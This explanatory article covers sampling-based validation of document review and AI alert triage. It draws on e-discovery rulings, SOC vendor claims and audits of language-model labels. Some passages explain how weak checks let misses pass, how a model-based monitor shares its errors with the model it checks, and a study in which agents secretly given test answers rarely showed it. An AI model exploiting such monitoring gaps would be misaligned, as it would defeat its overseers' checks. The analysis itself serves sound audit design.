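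In an *elusion test*, lawyers for the company that ran the search carry out a random audit of the documents it left behind.

### Why a judge ordered the test in a drug-price case

In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt, the plaintiffs accused a drug company of using racketeering and antitrust violations to raise the price of Acthar, a treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants. Both sides agreed to search with keywords and to tell each other how many documents each keyword would retrieve. They disagreed about what to do after the company handed over the results.

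Mallinckrodt's side offered to discuss more keywords if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of documents was missing. The plaintiffs would have had to work out what was missing without seeing the documents the keywords had not retrieved. They asked instead for a random sample of those documents, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

Judge Iain Johnston of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the sample. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who hands over documents certifies that the disclosure is complete and correct, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. Johnston reasoned that a random sample helps support that certification. Lawyers already sampled this way after technology-assisted review (TAR), and the defendants gave no reason why lawyers couldn't do the same after a keyword search.

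The defendants objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. Johnston expected the sample to be small for a case of this size. He also weighed the potentially huge damages, the company's resources and the fact that it held most of the relevant information. The plaintiffs' margin of error implies a sample of about 2,400 documents. At $2.45 a document, the average in the case that Ahmadia and colleagues cite, reading them would cost about $5,900. Even ten times that would be a minor expense in what Johnston called a "bet the company" case.

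He put off deciding whether to order a wider search. If the sample turned up relevant documents and the plaintiffs wanted to search further, the court would weigh the costs again and might make the plaintiffs pay some of them. The defendants could also return to court with evidence that the sample itself was too burdensome.

Johnston observed that lawyers often prefer not to know what a search missed, because finding out costs money and a bad answer costs more. U.S. Bank's compliance department had the same incentive not to look, and a committee there could simply end the tests. But Mallinckrodt faced an opponent who wanted the missing documents and could ask a judge to order a sample.

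Courts generally let the side that holds the documents choose how to search them. The opponent has no automatic right to an elusion test and has to persuade a judge that the proposed checks are inadequate.

### What must follow when the sample finds something

The patent case Deal Genius v. O2COOL shows what the two sides may still dispute after the test. The court had ordered Deal Genius to redo an email search and then sample the documents it didn't return. The new search produced 54 documents. Deal Genius then sampled 2,397 of the other 590,706 and found two relevant ones.

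O2COOL proposed another combination of keywords, which retrieved 28 documents, all relevant. It then proposed a broader combination, which retrieved 50 documents including attachments. Deal Genius refused to read them, arguing that the new keywords were unrelated to the two documents in the sample and that O2COOL had missed a seven-day deadline for raising concerns about the test.

The court had appointed a lawyer, Philip Favro, as special master to settle such disputes. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), he told Deal Genius to read the 50 documents and hand over any that were relevant. The sample was meant to ensure that Deal Genius handed over other relevant documents too, so a follow-up search didn't need to target documents like those the sample had found. Deal Genius had also given up any objection about the deadline when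 it agreed to run the first new search.

The elusion rate was only 0.08%. Favro applied it to the pool, which had by then grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Reading the whole pool to find them would have been disproportionate, but O2COOL's first new search had found 28 relevant documents and no irrelevant ones.

The result was poor despite the low rate. With two relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed in the original pool is about 60 to 1,800. Even the lower figure exceeds the 54 documents that the redone search produced, although Deal Genius had handed over other emails at other times.

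Favro also doubted the test because the sample contained none of the 28 documents that the new keywords found. This is weak evidence against the test, because a random sample of 2,397 documents from 590,706 has only an 11% chance of including any of 28 particular documents.

### From six relevant documents to a range for recall

Suppose a company's lawyers leave 800,000 documents unread. They sample 1,500 of these and find six relevant, an elusion rate of 0.4%, so the search probably missed about 3,200. If it found 12,800 relevant documents, its recall is

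12,800 / (12,800 + 3,200) = 80%.

Because the estimate is based on only six relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, which gives a wide range for recall. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* points out that the same sample means something quite different if the search found fewer documents.

| | Fewest misses | Best estimate | Most misses |
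|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents missed | 1,200 | 3,200 | 6,900 |
| Recall if the search found 12,800 | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Recall if the search found 3,200 | 73% | 50% | 32% |

Some parties agree in advance to stop searching if the elusion rate is below a benchmark, and Favro gives 2% as an example. In this case, a 2% benchmark would allow the company to miss 16,000 relevant documents, more than it found. Favro warns that further searches may be worthwhile despite a low rate when the pool is large and relevant documents are rare.

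Starting from the lowest acceptable recall, as ACEDS recommends, makes more sense. To reach 75% recall, the company can miss at most 4,267 documents, or 0.53% of the pool. If the true rate is 0.4%, the company would need to sample about 11,500 documents to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.53%.

The usual sample is much smaller. Lawyers often ask for a 2% margin of error, as the plaintiffs did in Rockford, and this requires sampling about 2,400 documents. Grossman and Cormack object that many lawyers misunderstand this margin, which is two percentage points of the whole pool (here 16,000 documents), not 2% of the documents missed. The actual margin is narrower when relevant documents are rare, but lawyers can calculate it only after reading the sample. If a sample of 2,400 contained ten relevant documents, recall could still be anywhere from 68% to 89%.

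Ahmadia and colleagues give a similar example, in which recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. They suggest that a company may report such a range openly if narrowing it would cost too much. Their range is too narrow, because they treat an earlier estimate of the total number of relevant documents as exact.

### Documents that lawyers read and rejected

The calculation above assumes that lawyers correctly judged every document they read. An elusion test can't find relevant documents that they rejected, just as a sample of unflagged payments can't find suspicious ones that a bank's investigators dismissed. The calculation also counts irrelevant documents as relevant ones that the search found if lawyers marked them as relevant.

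Measuring these errors requires sampling all three groups. Suppose the company's lawyers read 40,000 documents, marked 12,800 as relevant and rejected the other 27,200. The table uses error rates that Grossman and Cormack consider plausible for documents that lawyers have read.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant | 12,800 | 400 | 280 | 8,960 |
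| Read and rejected | 27,200 | 400 | 40 | 2,720 |
| Never read | 800,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 3,200 |

The collection contains an estimated 14,880 relevant documents, of which the company found 8,960. Recall is therefore 60%, not 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A simple random sample of 2,300 documents from the whole collection would contain only about 41 relevant ones, and the margin would be about 15 points.

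In a 2024 study of 169,000 documents, O'Halloran and colleagues compared an elusion-based estimate of recall with one based on samples from all the groups. The elusion-based estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher in the five comparisons that ACEDS reports. The largest gap was 91% versus 55%. These comparisons may not be typical, because ACEDS chose them from a larger set and its writer advises plaintiffs. But one would expect an error in this direction, and the Redgrave test described earlier is consistent with it.

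Reviewers should judge the samples blind. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the three samples together and giving them to an independent reviewer who doesn't know which sample each document came from. A reviewer who knows that colleagues already rejected a document is more likely to reject it too. Ahmadia and colleagues also start with a blind reading, but then let reviewers see the original decisions and reconsider where they disagree. This can correct mistakes, but it can also lead reviewers to defer to the original decisions, so Ahmadia and colleagues recommend logging every change.

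Honest reviewers also disagree. According to Grossman and Cormack, when two equally competent teams read the same documents, each will mark as relevant no more than about 70% of those the other marked. Even a very good review may therefore score only about 70% against an independent reading. A judge used to seeing 80% from elusion tests shouldn't demand the same from a blind sample of all three groups, which is a much harder test.

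Some courts now require parties to sample more than the unread pool. Grossman, as special master in a 2018 antitrust case over broiler chickens, drew up a protocol that samples all three groups. In 2024 the court handling passengers' sexual assault claims against Uber rejected the company's proposal to sample only the unread pool. In April 2025 Judge Rukhsanah Singh rejected the same kind of proposal from Express Scripts, a defendant in litigation over insulin prices, as eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) and ACEDS report. She was reluctant to impose an opponent's method on Express Scripts, but the company had not shown that its own method would give a reliable figure for recall.

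### How a poor search can pass

A company can lower its elusion rate without finding any more relevant documents by adding irrelevant ones to the pool. Deal Genius collected the entire mailboxes of two people, about 650,000 emails, although the court had asked for only about four years of email. Favro concluded that the extra emails made the low rate potentially misleading. In the worked example, another 800,000 irrelevant documents would halve the rate to 0.2%. The estimated number of misses would stay the same on average, but a sample of 1,500 would then contain about three relevant documents, and recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on dates and mailboxes before the search, and by reporting the numbers of documents missed and found as well as the rate.

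A narrow definition of relevance also helps a poor search pass. If the lawyers count only three of the six documents in the example as relevant, estimated recall rises from 80% to 89%. Blind reading doesn't prevent this when the reviewer works for the company and applies its narrow definition throughout. The opponent can check the definition only by seeing some of the documents the reviewer rejected. The Illinois court cited a 2017 case, Winfield v. New York, in which the judge required one side to hand over a random sample of documents it had judged irrelevant.

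The timing of the test also matters. In the most common form of TAR, lawyers review the documents the software ranks highest, batch by batch, and can stop whenever they choose. If they test after every batch and stop at the first good result, they may be stopping because of a lucky sample. The insulin plaintiffs objected that Express Scripts had set no stopping rule, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. But fixing a rule at the start has a drawback, because nobody yet knows how many relevant documents there are or how hard they will be to find. A reasonable compromise is to fix the sampling procedure in advance, disclose every test result and decide whether to search further once the results are in.

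Companies can also leave an earlier stage of the search out of the test. Many use keywords to shrink a collection before TAR starts. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if the keywords, the software and the lawyers each catch 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the company finds only 34% of all the relevant documents. Testing only the documents that TAR rejected would miss those the keywords had removed, so the sample has to include both. It still can't cover documents that nobody collected or that no longer exist. In the O2COOL case, emails belonging to one of the five Deal Genius employees covered by the search had been lost.

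Even an accurate recall figure counts every relevant document equally. Grossman and Cormack warn that most of the relevant documents in a typical case resemble one another and matter little, while a few unusual ones may matter a great deal. They recommend adding targeted searches for the unusual ones, much as O2COOL did.

Practice remains unsettled. In April, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) told the parties in litigation over GLP-1 drugs to discuss their search methods with each other. In another case, the parties used their July *Joint Status Report* (2026) to ask the judge to settle disputes about how to validate the keywords and the results of technology-assisted review (TAR).

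### When a language model classifies the documents

Some lawyers now give a language model written instructions on what counts as relevant and have it classify every document. Every relevant document the model wrongly rejects is then in the pool that an elusion test samples. This closes the gap left when lawyers read and reject documents themselves, since the test doesn't sample those documents. The gap returns when lawyers check the documents the model selected and reject some of them.

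Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, recommend testing the model before it classifies the whole collection. Lawyers refine the model's instructions on a small set of documents, then compare its answers with human decisions on a separate random sample of about 1,000. Whoever writes the instructions should not see that sample. If the model does badly, the lawyers can rewrite the instructions before paying for the full run. An ordinary elusion test finds the same problem only after the review, when the deadline for handing over documents may be close or past.

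A sample of 1,000 may be too small, though. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the sample contains about 20 relevant documents. A model that finds 16 of them has an estimated recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Ahmadia and colleagues acknowledge that their figure assumes relevant documents are reasonably common.

They also recommend sampling the whole collection again at the end, because lawyers may have added documents or overruled the model since the first test. One study they cite found recall of 96% for a generative AI system and about 55% for human reviewers. If that held generally, lawyers who overruled the model could make the result worse. A final sample would show this if the people judging it were more careful than those lawyers.

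The model usually produces an explanation with each decision, and reading some of these explanations can reveal a misunderstanding of the instructions. Ahmadia and colleagues caution that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may make reviewers too trusting, so they do not accept explanations as a substitute for sampling.

A new version of the language model can make an earlier test obsolete, as can happen when a bank retrains its model. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new test if the model or the instructions change, or if the documents change substantially. If the supplier updates the model during a review, the lawyers should also sample the documents classified before and after the update separately, because a single figure for the whole collection could hide a sharp fall in recall after the update.

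## Alerts and records that language models close or leave unflagged

A law firm's language model classifies a collection once, and lawyers can sample the results before they hand anything over. Security teams use language models on cases that keep arriving. In a *security operations centre* (SOC), software raises an alert when it detects unusual activity, such as a login from a new country, and an analyst decides whether an intruder caused it. Several companies now sell AI that investigates each alert first. Some of these systems only suggest a verdict, while others close the alerts they classify as harmless before anyone reads them.

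The closed alerts are an unflagged pool, and if an intruder is behind one of them, the miss goes unnoticed. Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, or about 3,000. An AI that investigates every alert and misses some attacks could still be an improvement on that. But a closed alert looks settled, unlike an ignored one, which stays on the list as unread.

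### How vendors describe their own checks

Five companies have described how they check such systems or how accurate the systems are. All five sell the systems or services they describe, and none reports an independently measured miss rate.

Analysts at Intezer review a random 5% of all alerts each week, according to *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025). Tevet, the company's chief executive, puts the margin of error below 2% at 95% confidence and says the AI sent 3.81% of alerts back to customers in 2024.

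That margin is narrow enough for measuring overall accuracy but far too wide for tracking missed attacks. Suppose the AI handles 100,000 alerts in a week and wrongly closes 50 real attacks, which lowers its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. If the misses doubled to 100, accuracy would fall by another 0.05 points, too little to detect with a margin of two points. The 5,000 reviewed alerts could still reveal the increase if Intezer counted misses separately, because they would include two or three of the 50 misses, or about five of the 100. Tevet says Intezer monitors accuracy on real threats but gives no figure.

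Dropzone AI says it applies ISO 2859-1, an international standard for factory inspection, to its AI's investigations. Analysts review samples, and the company tracks recall and the share of escalated alerts that needed escalation. It uses rolling averages over several periods so that one bad week does not distort the long-term trend. This also makes a sudden failure harder to see, because a one-week drop lowers a 12-week average by only a twelfth as much. The company's account does not include sample sizes, tolerances or results.

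*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) describes how InfoGuard, a Swiss security firm, has adapted the same standard. The firm groups AI-assisted cases into batches by customer risk, incident type and how the AI was used. Reviewers sort errors into three classes: Class A for errors that can cause real harm, such as missing a serious attack, Class B for faults such as an unintelligible justification, and Class C for procedural slips. Each class has its own tolerance, and a case with several errors counts under the most serious one. An application selects cases at random every week, with a higher quota for critical ones, so staff can't choose which cases reviewers see. Bortoluzzi does not give the tolerances or any results.

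Elastic, which makes search and security software, compares its AI's verdicts with the reasons its own analysts record when they close cases. Agreement rose from 60% to 92% after the company gave the AI more background on each alert. However, the analysts see the AI's verdict first and can accept it and close the case with one click. If an analyst in a hurry accepts a wrong verdict, that verdict counts as correct. The 92% figure also doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, which have very different consequences.

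### What 99.93% leaves out

Rapid7 advertises 99.93% "benign alert accuracy", which it also calls a "benign alert closure rate". This seems to mean that the AI correctly closes 99.93% of harmless alerts. If so, the figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the AI closes by mistake, and software that closed every alert unread would score 100%. Suppose 1,000 out of 1,000,000 alerts are real attacks. The AI would close all but about 700 of the 999,000 harmless alerts, which would save a lot of work, but the figure would be the same whether it escalated all 1,000 attacks or none of them.

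The figure could also mean that 99.93% of the alerts the AI closes are harmless, which would make the elusion rate 0.07%. If the AI closed roughly 999,000 alerts, it would then miss about 700 of 1,000 attacks, a recall of 30%. Rapid7 probably does not mean this, because it says its platform processes more than 8 trillion alerts a week, and 0.07% of those would be 5.6 billion attacks. On either reading, customers can't tell from the announcement what share of attacks the AI catches.

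### Acceptance sampling for screws and for intrusions

In *acceptance sampling*, the method behind ISO 2859-1, a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. The buyer first sets an *acceptable quality level*, the largest share of defective items it will tolerate on average over many batches. Tables in the standard then give the sample size and the number of defects that leads to rejection.

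Suppose a factory buys screws in batches of 10,000, inspects 200 from each batch and accepts the batch if at most five of those 200 are defective. A batch with 1% defective screws passes 98% of the time, and a batch with 5% passes 6% of the time. The factory can tolerate 100 bad screws in a batch because a worker whose screw doesn't fit can take another.

If the batch instead consists of 10,000 alerts that an AI closed, a 1% defect rate means 100 missed attacks, and the plan would still accept the batch 98% of the time. Unlike a defective item, a missed attack won't be discovered when a worker tries to use it. A single missed attack may also cost more than the AI saved on the other 9,999 alerts.

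InfoGuard's very small tolerance for Class A errors is therefore sensible. But even a rule that rejects the batch after a single miss often fails when attacks are rare:

| Missed attacks among 10,000 closed alerts | Batch passes if the sample may contain up to 5 | Batch passes if the sample may contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 98% | 13% |
| 300 | 44% | 0.2% |
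| 500 | 6% | under 0.1% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single missed attack, reviewers would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 alerts.

In acceptance sampling, a factory can send a rejected batch back to the supplier, but a security team has to read the rest of the alerts itself. Suppose every batch of 10,000 alerts contains about ten missed attacks, and the team reads the whole batch whenever its sample of 200 includes a miss. It would read about 2,000 alerts per batch on average and find about a fifth of the misses, no more than if it had picked 2,000 alerts at random. Acceptance sampling does better when misses cluster in a few bad batches, as they might after a faulty software update.

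Under the standard, as Bortoluzzi describes it, a team also inspects more closely after frequent rejections and less closely after a run of good batches, and may eventually accept some batches without inspecting them in detail. When attacks are rare, a run of good batches can easily be luck. Suppose an AI misses ten attacks in every 10,000 alerts it closes, and the team samples 200 closed alerts from each batch. There is more than a one-in-three chance that the samples from five batches will contain no missed attacks. The team would then review fewer alerts even though the AI had not improved.

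### Re-reading what a model flagged and what it did not

Researchers who use language models to label records have published more detailed audits. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a small language model judge whether each of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings was for a fully remote job. Employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, and the model missed 2,637 (55%) of them.

The model flagged 2,450 postings, including about 300 that employers had not marked. Of those 300, 86% were remote according to their text, and about 95% of all the model's flags were right. Checking only the flagged postings would have made the model look excellent.

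Farahat divided the collection into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag a posting, given its industry, experience level and type of work, then sampled both flagged and unflagged postings from every group, 650 in all. A person and a second language model each read the postings without seeing the first model's label or the salary. They quoted the words that decided each case, and a written rule settled their disagreements. The audit found 73 misses and 14 false positives. After weighting for the uneven sampling, there were about 21 misses for every false positive.

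The miss rate depends on what counts as remote. Only about 27% of the missed postings said in their text that the job was remote. About half didn't mention it either way, so the model could not have identified them from the text. But employers had also failed to mark some jobs that the text described as remote. Based on the text alone, Farahat estimates that 12.7% of the jobs were remote, or about 4,500. The model correctly flagged about 2,300, so it still missed roughly half.

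The misses were also systematic. The postings the model missed were about twice as long as those it caught, and often mentioned remote work once, in the middle or at the end. They also paid about 8% more than the postings it caught in the same group. Remote jobs therefore appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs when the model's labels were used, while the corrected estimate was about 15%. Labelling ten times as many postings would not have reduced this error. An AI that reads security logs might similarly overlook an attack that leaves one line in a long record.

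Farahat also proposes a rule for deciding which group to sample next. A pilot of 150 to 300 records from both groups shows the ratio of misses to false positives, and how much the wrongly labelled records differ from the correctly labelled ones in the quantity of interest (here, pay). Farahat uses these results to calculate what share of the error in the final estimate comes from misses. Reviewers next sample the unflagged group if misses clearly cause most of the error, the flagged group if false positives clearly do, and both if the pilot is inconclusive.

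| Labels audited | Records read | Share of error due to misses (90% interval) | Sample next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 350 | 91% (58% to 99%) | Unflagged |
| Language model plus a rule about job location | 350 | 51% (13% to 84%) | Both |
| Simulated labels, random errors | 400 | 45% (12% to 80%) | Both |
| Simulated labels, random errors | 1,500 | 21% (2% to 52%) | Flagged |

The location rule treated a job as remote if its location was listed only as "United States". It raised recall from 45% to 72% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, so fewer than half were now missed.

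Once the group is chosen, most reviews go to large strata where the pilot's errors mattered most. If the pilot read 30 records from a stratum and found no errors, Farahat assumes an error rate of 3/30, or 10%, instead of zero. Otherwise the rule would assign no reviews to that stratum, even though the pilot had barely examined it. The audit read 336 of about 28,500 unflagged postings with no keyword for remote work and found no remote jobs. That put the share of remote jobs in these postings below 0.9%, so there could still be up to about 250.

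A security team can spend almost all of its audit on the closed alerts, because its analysts investigate the escalated ones anyway and so learn which were false alarms.

### Correcting a machine's total with human readings

People can also correct a total that a machine has computed from every record by reading a few of the records themselves. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) tried to measure how much private grant money US universities received for research. Funders describe each grant briefly on a tax form, and the forms contained 121,070 different descriptions. A rule-based program and three language models each classified all of them. For the $102.2 billion in grants paid for 2020 to 2024, their totals for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion.

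Three people then read 651 of the descriptions, in a sample that favoured those covering the most money. They discussed the 152 on which they disagreed about whether the purpose was research, and agreed on an answer for each. The sample shows, for each machine, how much money it wrongly counted as research and how much research money it missed:

corrected total = machine's total − money wrongly counted + money missed

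Suppose a model's total is $15.0 billion. After weighting, the sample suggests that the model wrongly counted $2.4 billion and missed $1.0 billion. The corrected total is then $13.6 billion. A machine that counts too little gets a correction in the other direction, so the totals converge:

| Machine | Its own total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $15.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $13.7 billion | $13.4 billion |
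| Rule-based program | $13.0 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $12.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

All four corrections rely on the same human readings, so their agreement does not prove that the true total is about $13.5 billion. Before their discussion, the three readers had given the same answer on only 77% of the texts. Using only one reader's labels would have put the total between $10.1 billion and $14.0 billion, depending on the reader. That spread is 2.7 times as wide as the 95% interval for sampling error.

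The models' totals also added little precision. The human sample alone gave $13.45 billion, with an interval almost as narrow. Koomullil had already used the language models' votes to divide the texts into strata, so the sample design already used most of the information in those votes. In a simulation that used a simple random sample of texts instead, the correction reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about seven. A security team that runs several models could likewise use their disagreements to decide which closed alerts to sample more heavily.

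Letting a model choose which texts people read can save more effort. In tests with 100 human labels, one such method had a typical error 42% smaller than sampling in proportion to dollars. But its intervals became too narrow when some texts had almost no chance of selection, and with a poorly calibrated model it could do worse than sampling by dollars. Koomullil found that giving every text a minimum chance of selection reduced both problems but did not eliminate either.

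### A hundred confirmed flaws

Measuring a screen's recall, the share of real cases it catches, requires enough confirmed cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports difficulty meeting this requirement. The team used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to scan transcripts of AI agents taking tests for flaws in the tests themselves. These flaws included answers the agent could look up, broken tools, easily guessed answers and unclear instructions about answer format.

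Mohl and colleagues calculate that a useful estimate of a scanner's sensitivity requires about 100 transcripts in which people have confirmed a flaw. With that many, the estimate for a scanner that catches half of the flaws is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. To find 100 flawed transcripts, people would have to read about 1,000 if 10% contain a flaw, and about 100,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

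The researchers limited how much they had to read by aiming to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They still confirmed only 62 cases of accessible answers, 20 of unclear formats, 19 of guessable answers and 10 of broken tools.

Oversampling flagged cases also makes the raw results misleading. GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts with unclear formats, a raw sensitivity of 70%. After weighting, the estimated sensitivity was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%, because the six it missed came from the much larger unflagged group, where each transcript that people read represented many others. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while they judged these transcripts, which may have made the scanners look better.

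Planted flaws, like planted slides, can supply positives quickly but may be too easy to catch. During development, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct answers. The scanners almost always caught agents that were told to reveal this, for example by announcing it. Agents without such instructions rarely gave clear signs of having the answer, and many ignored it and tried to do the task properly.

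### When the model changes

When a supplier replaces the model behind an AI system, every later decision comes from the new model, whereas ten analysts are unlikely to change their habits on the same day. Similarly, one wrong setting in an insurer's software affects every claim of the same kind.

The two scanners show how much a change of model could matter. With identical instructions, GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 74% of the transcripts with broken tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. Those estimates rest on only ten confirmed cases, but the two models also disagreed about whole categories of cases. In a test built around customer conversations, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged ordinary replies as leaked answers, and Claude did not. In another, GPT-5.4 often reported missing software as a fault, while Claude correctly treated installing it as part of the task. This is only indirect evidence about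 updates, because the models come from different companies and successive versions of one model may differ less.

Changing the information a model receives can also have a large effect. When Elastic gave its model extra information, agreement with its analysts rose from 60% to 92%, although the model itself stayed the same. A fault that cut off the extra information could presumably reverse that gain just as suddenly.

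Suppose an AI closes 10,000 alerts a day, including one real attack, and an update raises the number of missed attacks to ten a day. A team that reviews 5% of the closed alerts would find about 3.5 misses a week instead of one every three weeks. If three misses in a week trigger an alarm, the team would notice after about a week and a half on average. By then, the AI would have missed about 100 attacks.

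The team can avoid much of this delay if the supplier announces updates in advance. Before switching, it can run the new version on last month's alerts. If the new version closes 300 alerts that the old one escalated, the team can see at once how many were attacks, because analysts have already investigated all 300. This comparison can't reveal attacks that both versions close, so the team also needs a large random sample in the first days after the switch. Dropzone AI says it looks for immediate and long-term changes in performance after every update, but by then customers are already relying on the new version.

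### A second model as the checker

Human reviews are expensive, so a company may prefer to have a second model check the first. This would work very well if the two models made unrelated mistakes.

In Koomullil's sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disagreed with the human answer on 11% of texts and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14%. Both were wrong on 6% of texts, so Gemini repeated about half of Claude's errors. It would have repeated about 14% of them if the two models' errors were unrelated. All three language models were wrong on 25 of the 651 texts (3.8%), compared with the one or two expected if their errors were unrelated.

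Some of those 25 may be mistakes by the people, or texts so ambiguous that any reader could get them wrong. The number of shared errors was higher, between 42 and 70, when the standard was any one person's labels or the majority's.

The transcript scanners had a similar problem. People found accessible answers in 32 transcripts that Mohl and colleagues used for development. GPT-5.4 missed 15 of these, Claude missed 17, and both models missed 12 of the same ones. If GPT-5.4 had checked Claude's work, it would have caught only five of Claude's 17 misses (29%), although it caught 53% of the 32 overall.

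When two models miss the same flaws, an estimate of the total based on their findings will also be too low. Of the 32 flaws, GPT-5.4 found 17 and Claude found 15, with 12 in common, so together they found 20. A team that assumed the models' errors were independent would estimate the total at 17 × 15 / 12, or about 21, and wrongly conclude that the models had found almost all of the flaws.

How often the models miss the same cases depends on the task. For unclear answer formats, the two scanners caught an estimated 25% and 45% of cases separately and 61% together, about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In Farahat's audit, Claude checked job postings that a Qwen model had labelled. A person then reviewed a random sample of the postings Claude had judged on-site or uninformative, and overturned none of the 38 decisions that affected whether a job counted as remote. That is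 encouraging, but with only 38 decisions, the true error rate could still be nearly 8%.

A security team can use a second model to pick out closed alerts that a person should review, but people also need to read a random sample of the alerts that both models would close. In the transcripts, that group contained 12 of the 32 flaws.
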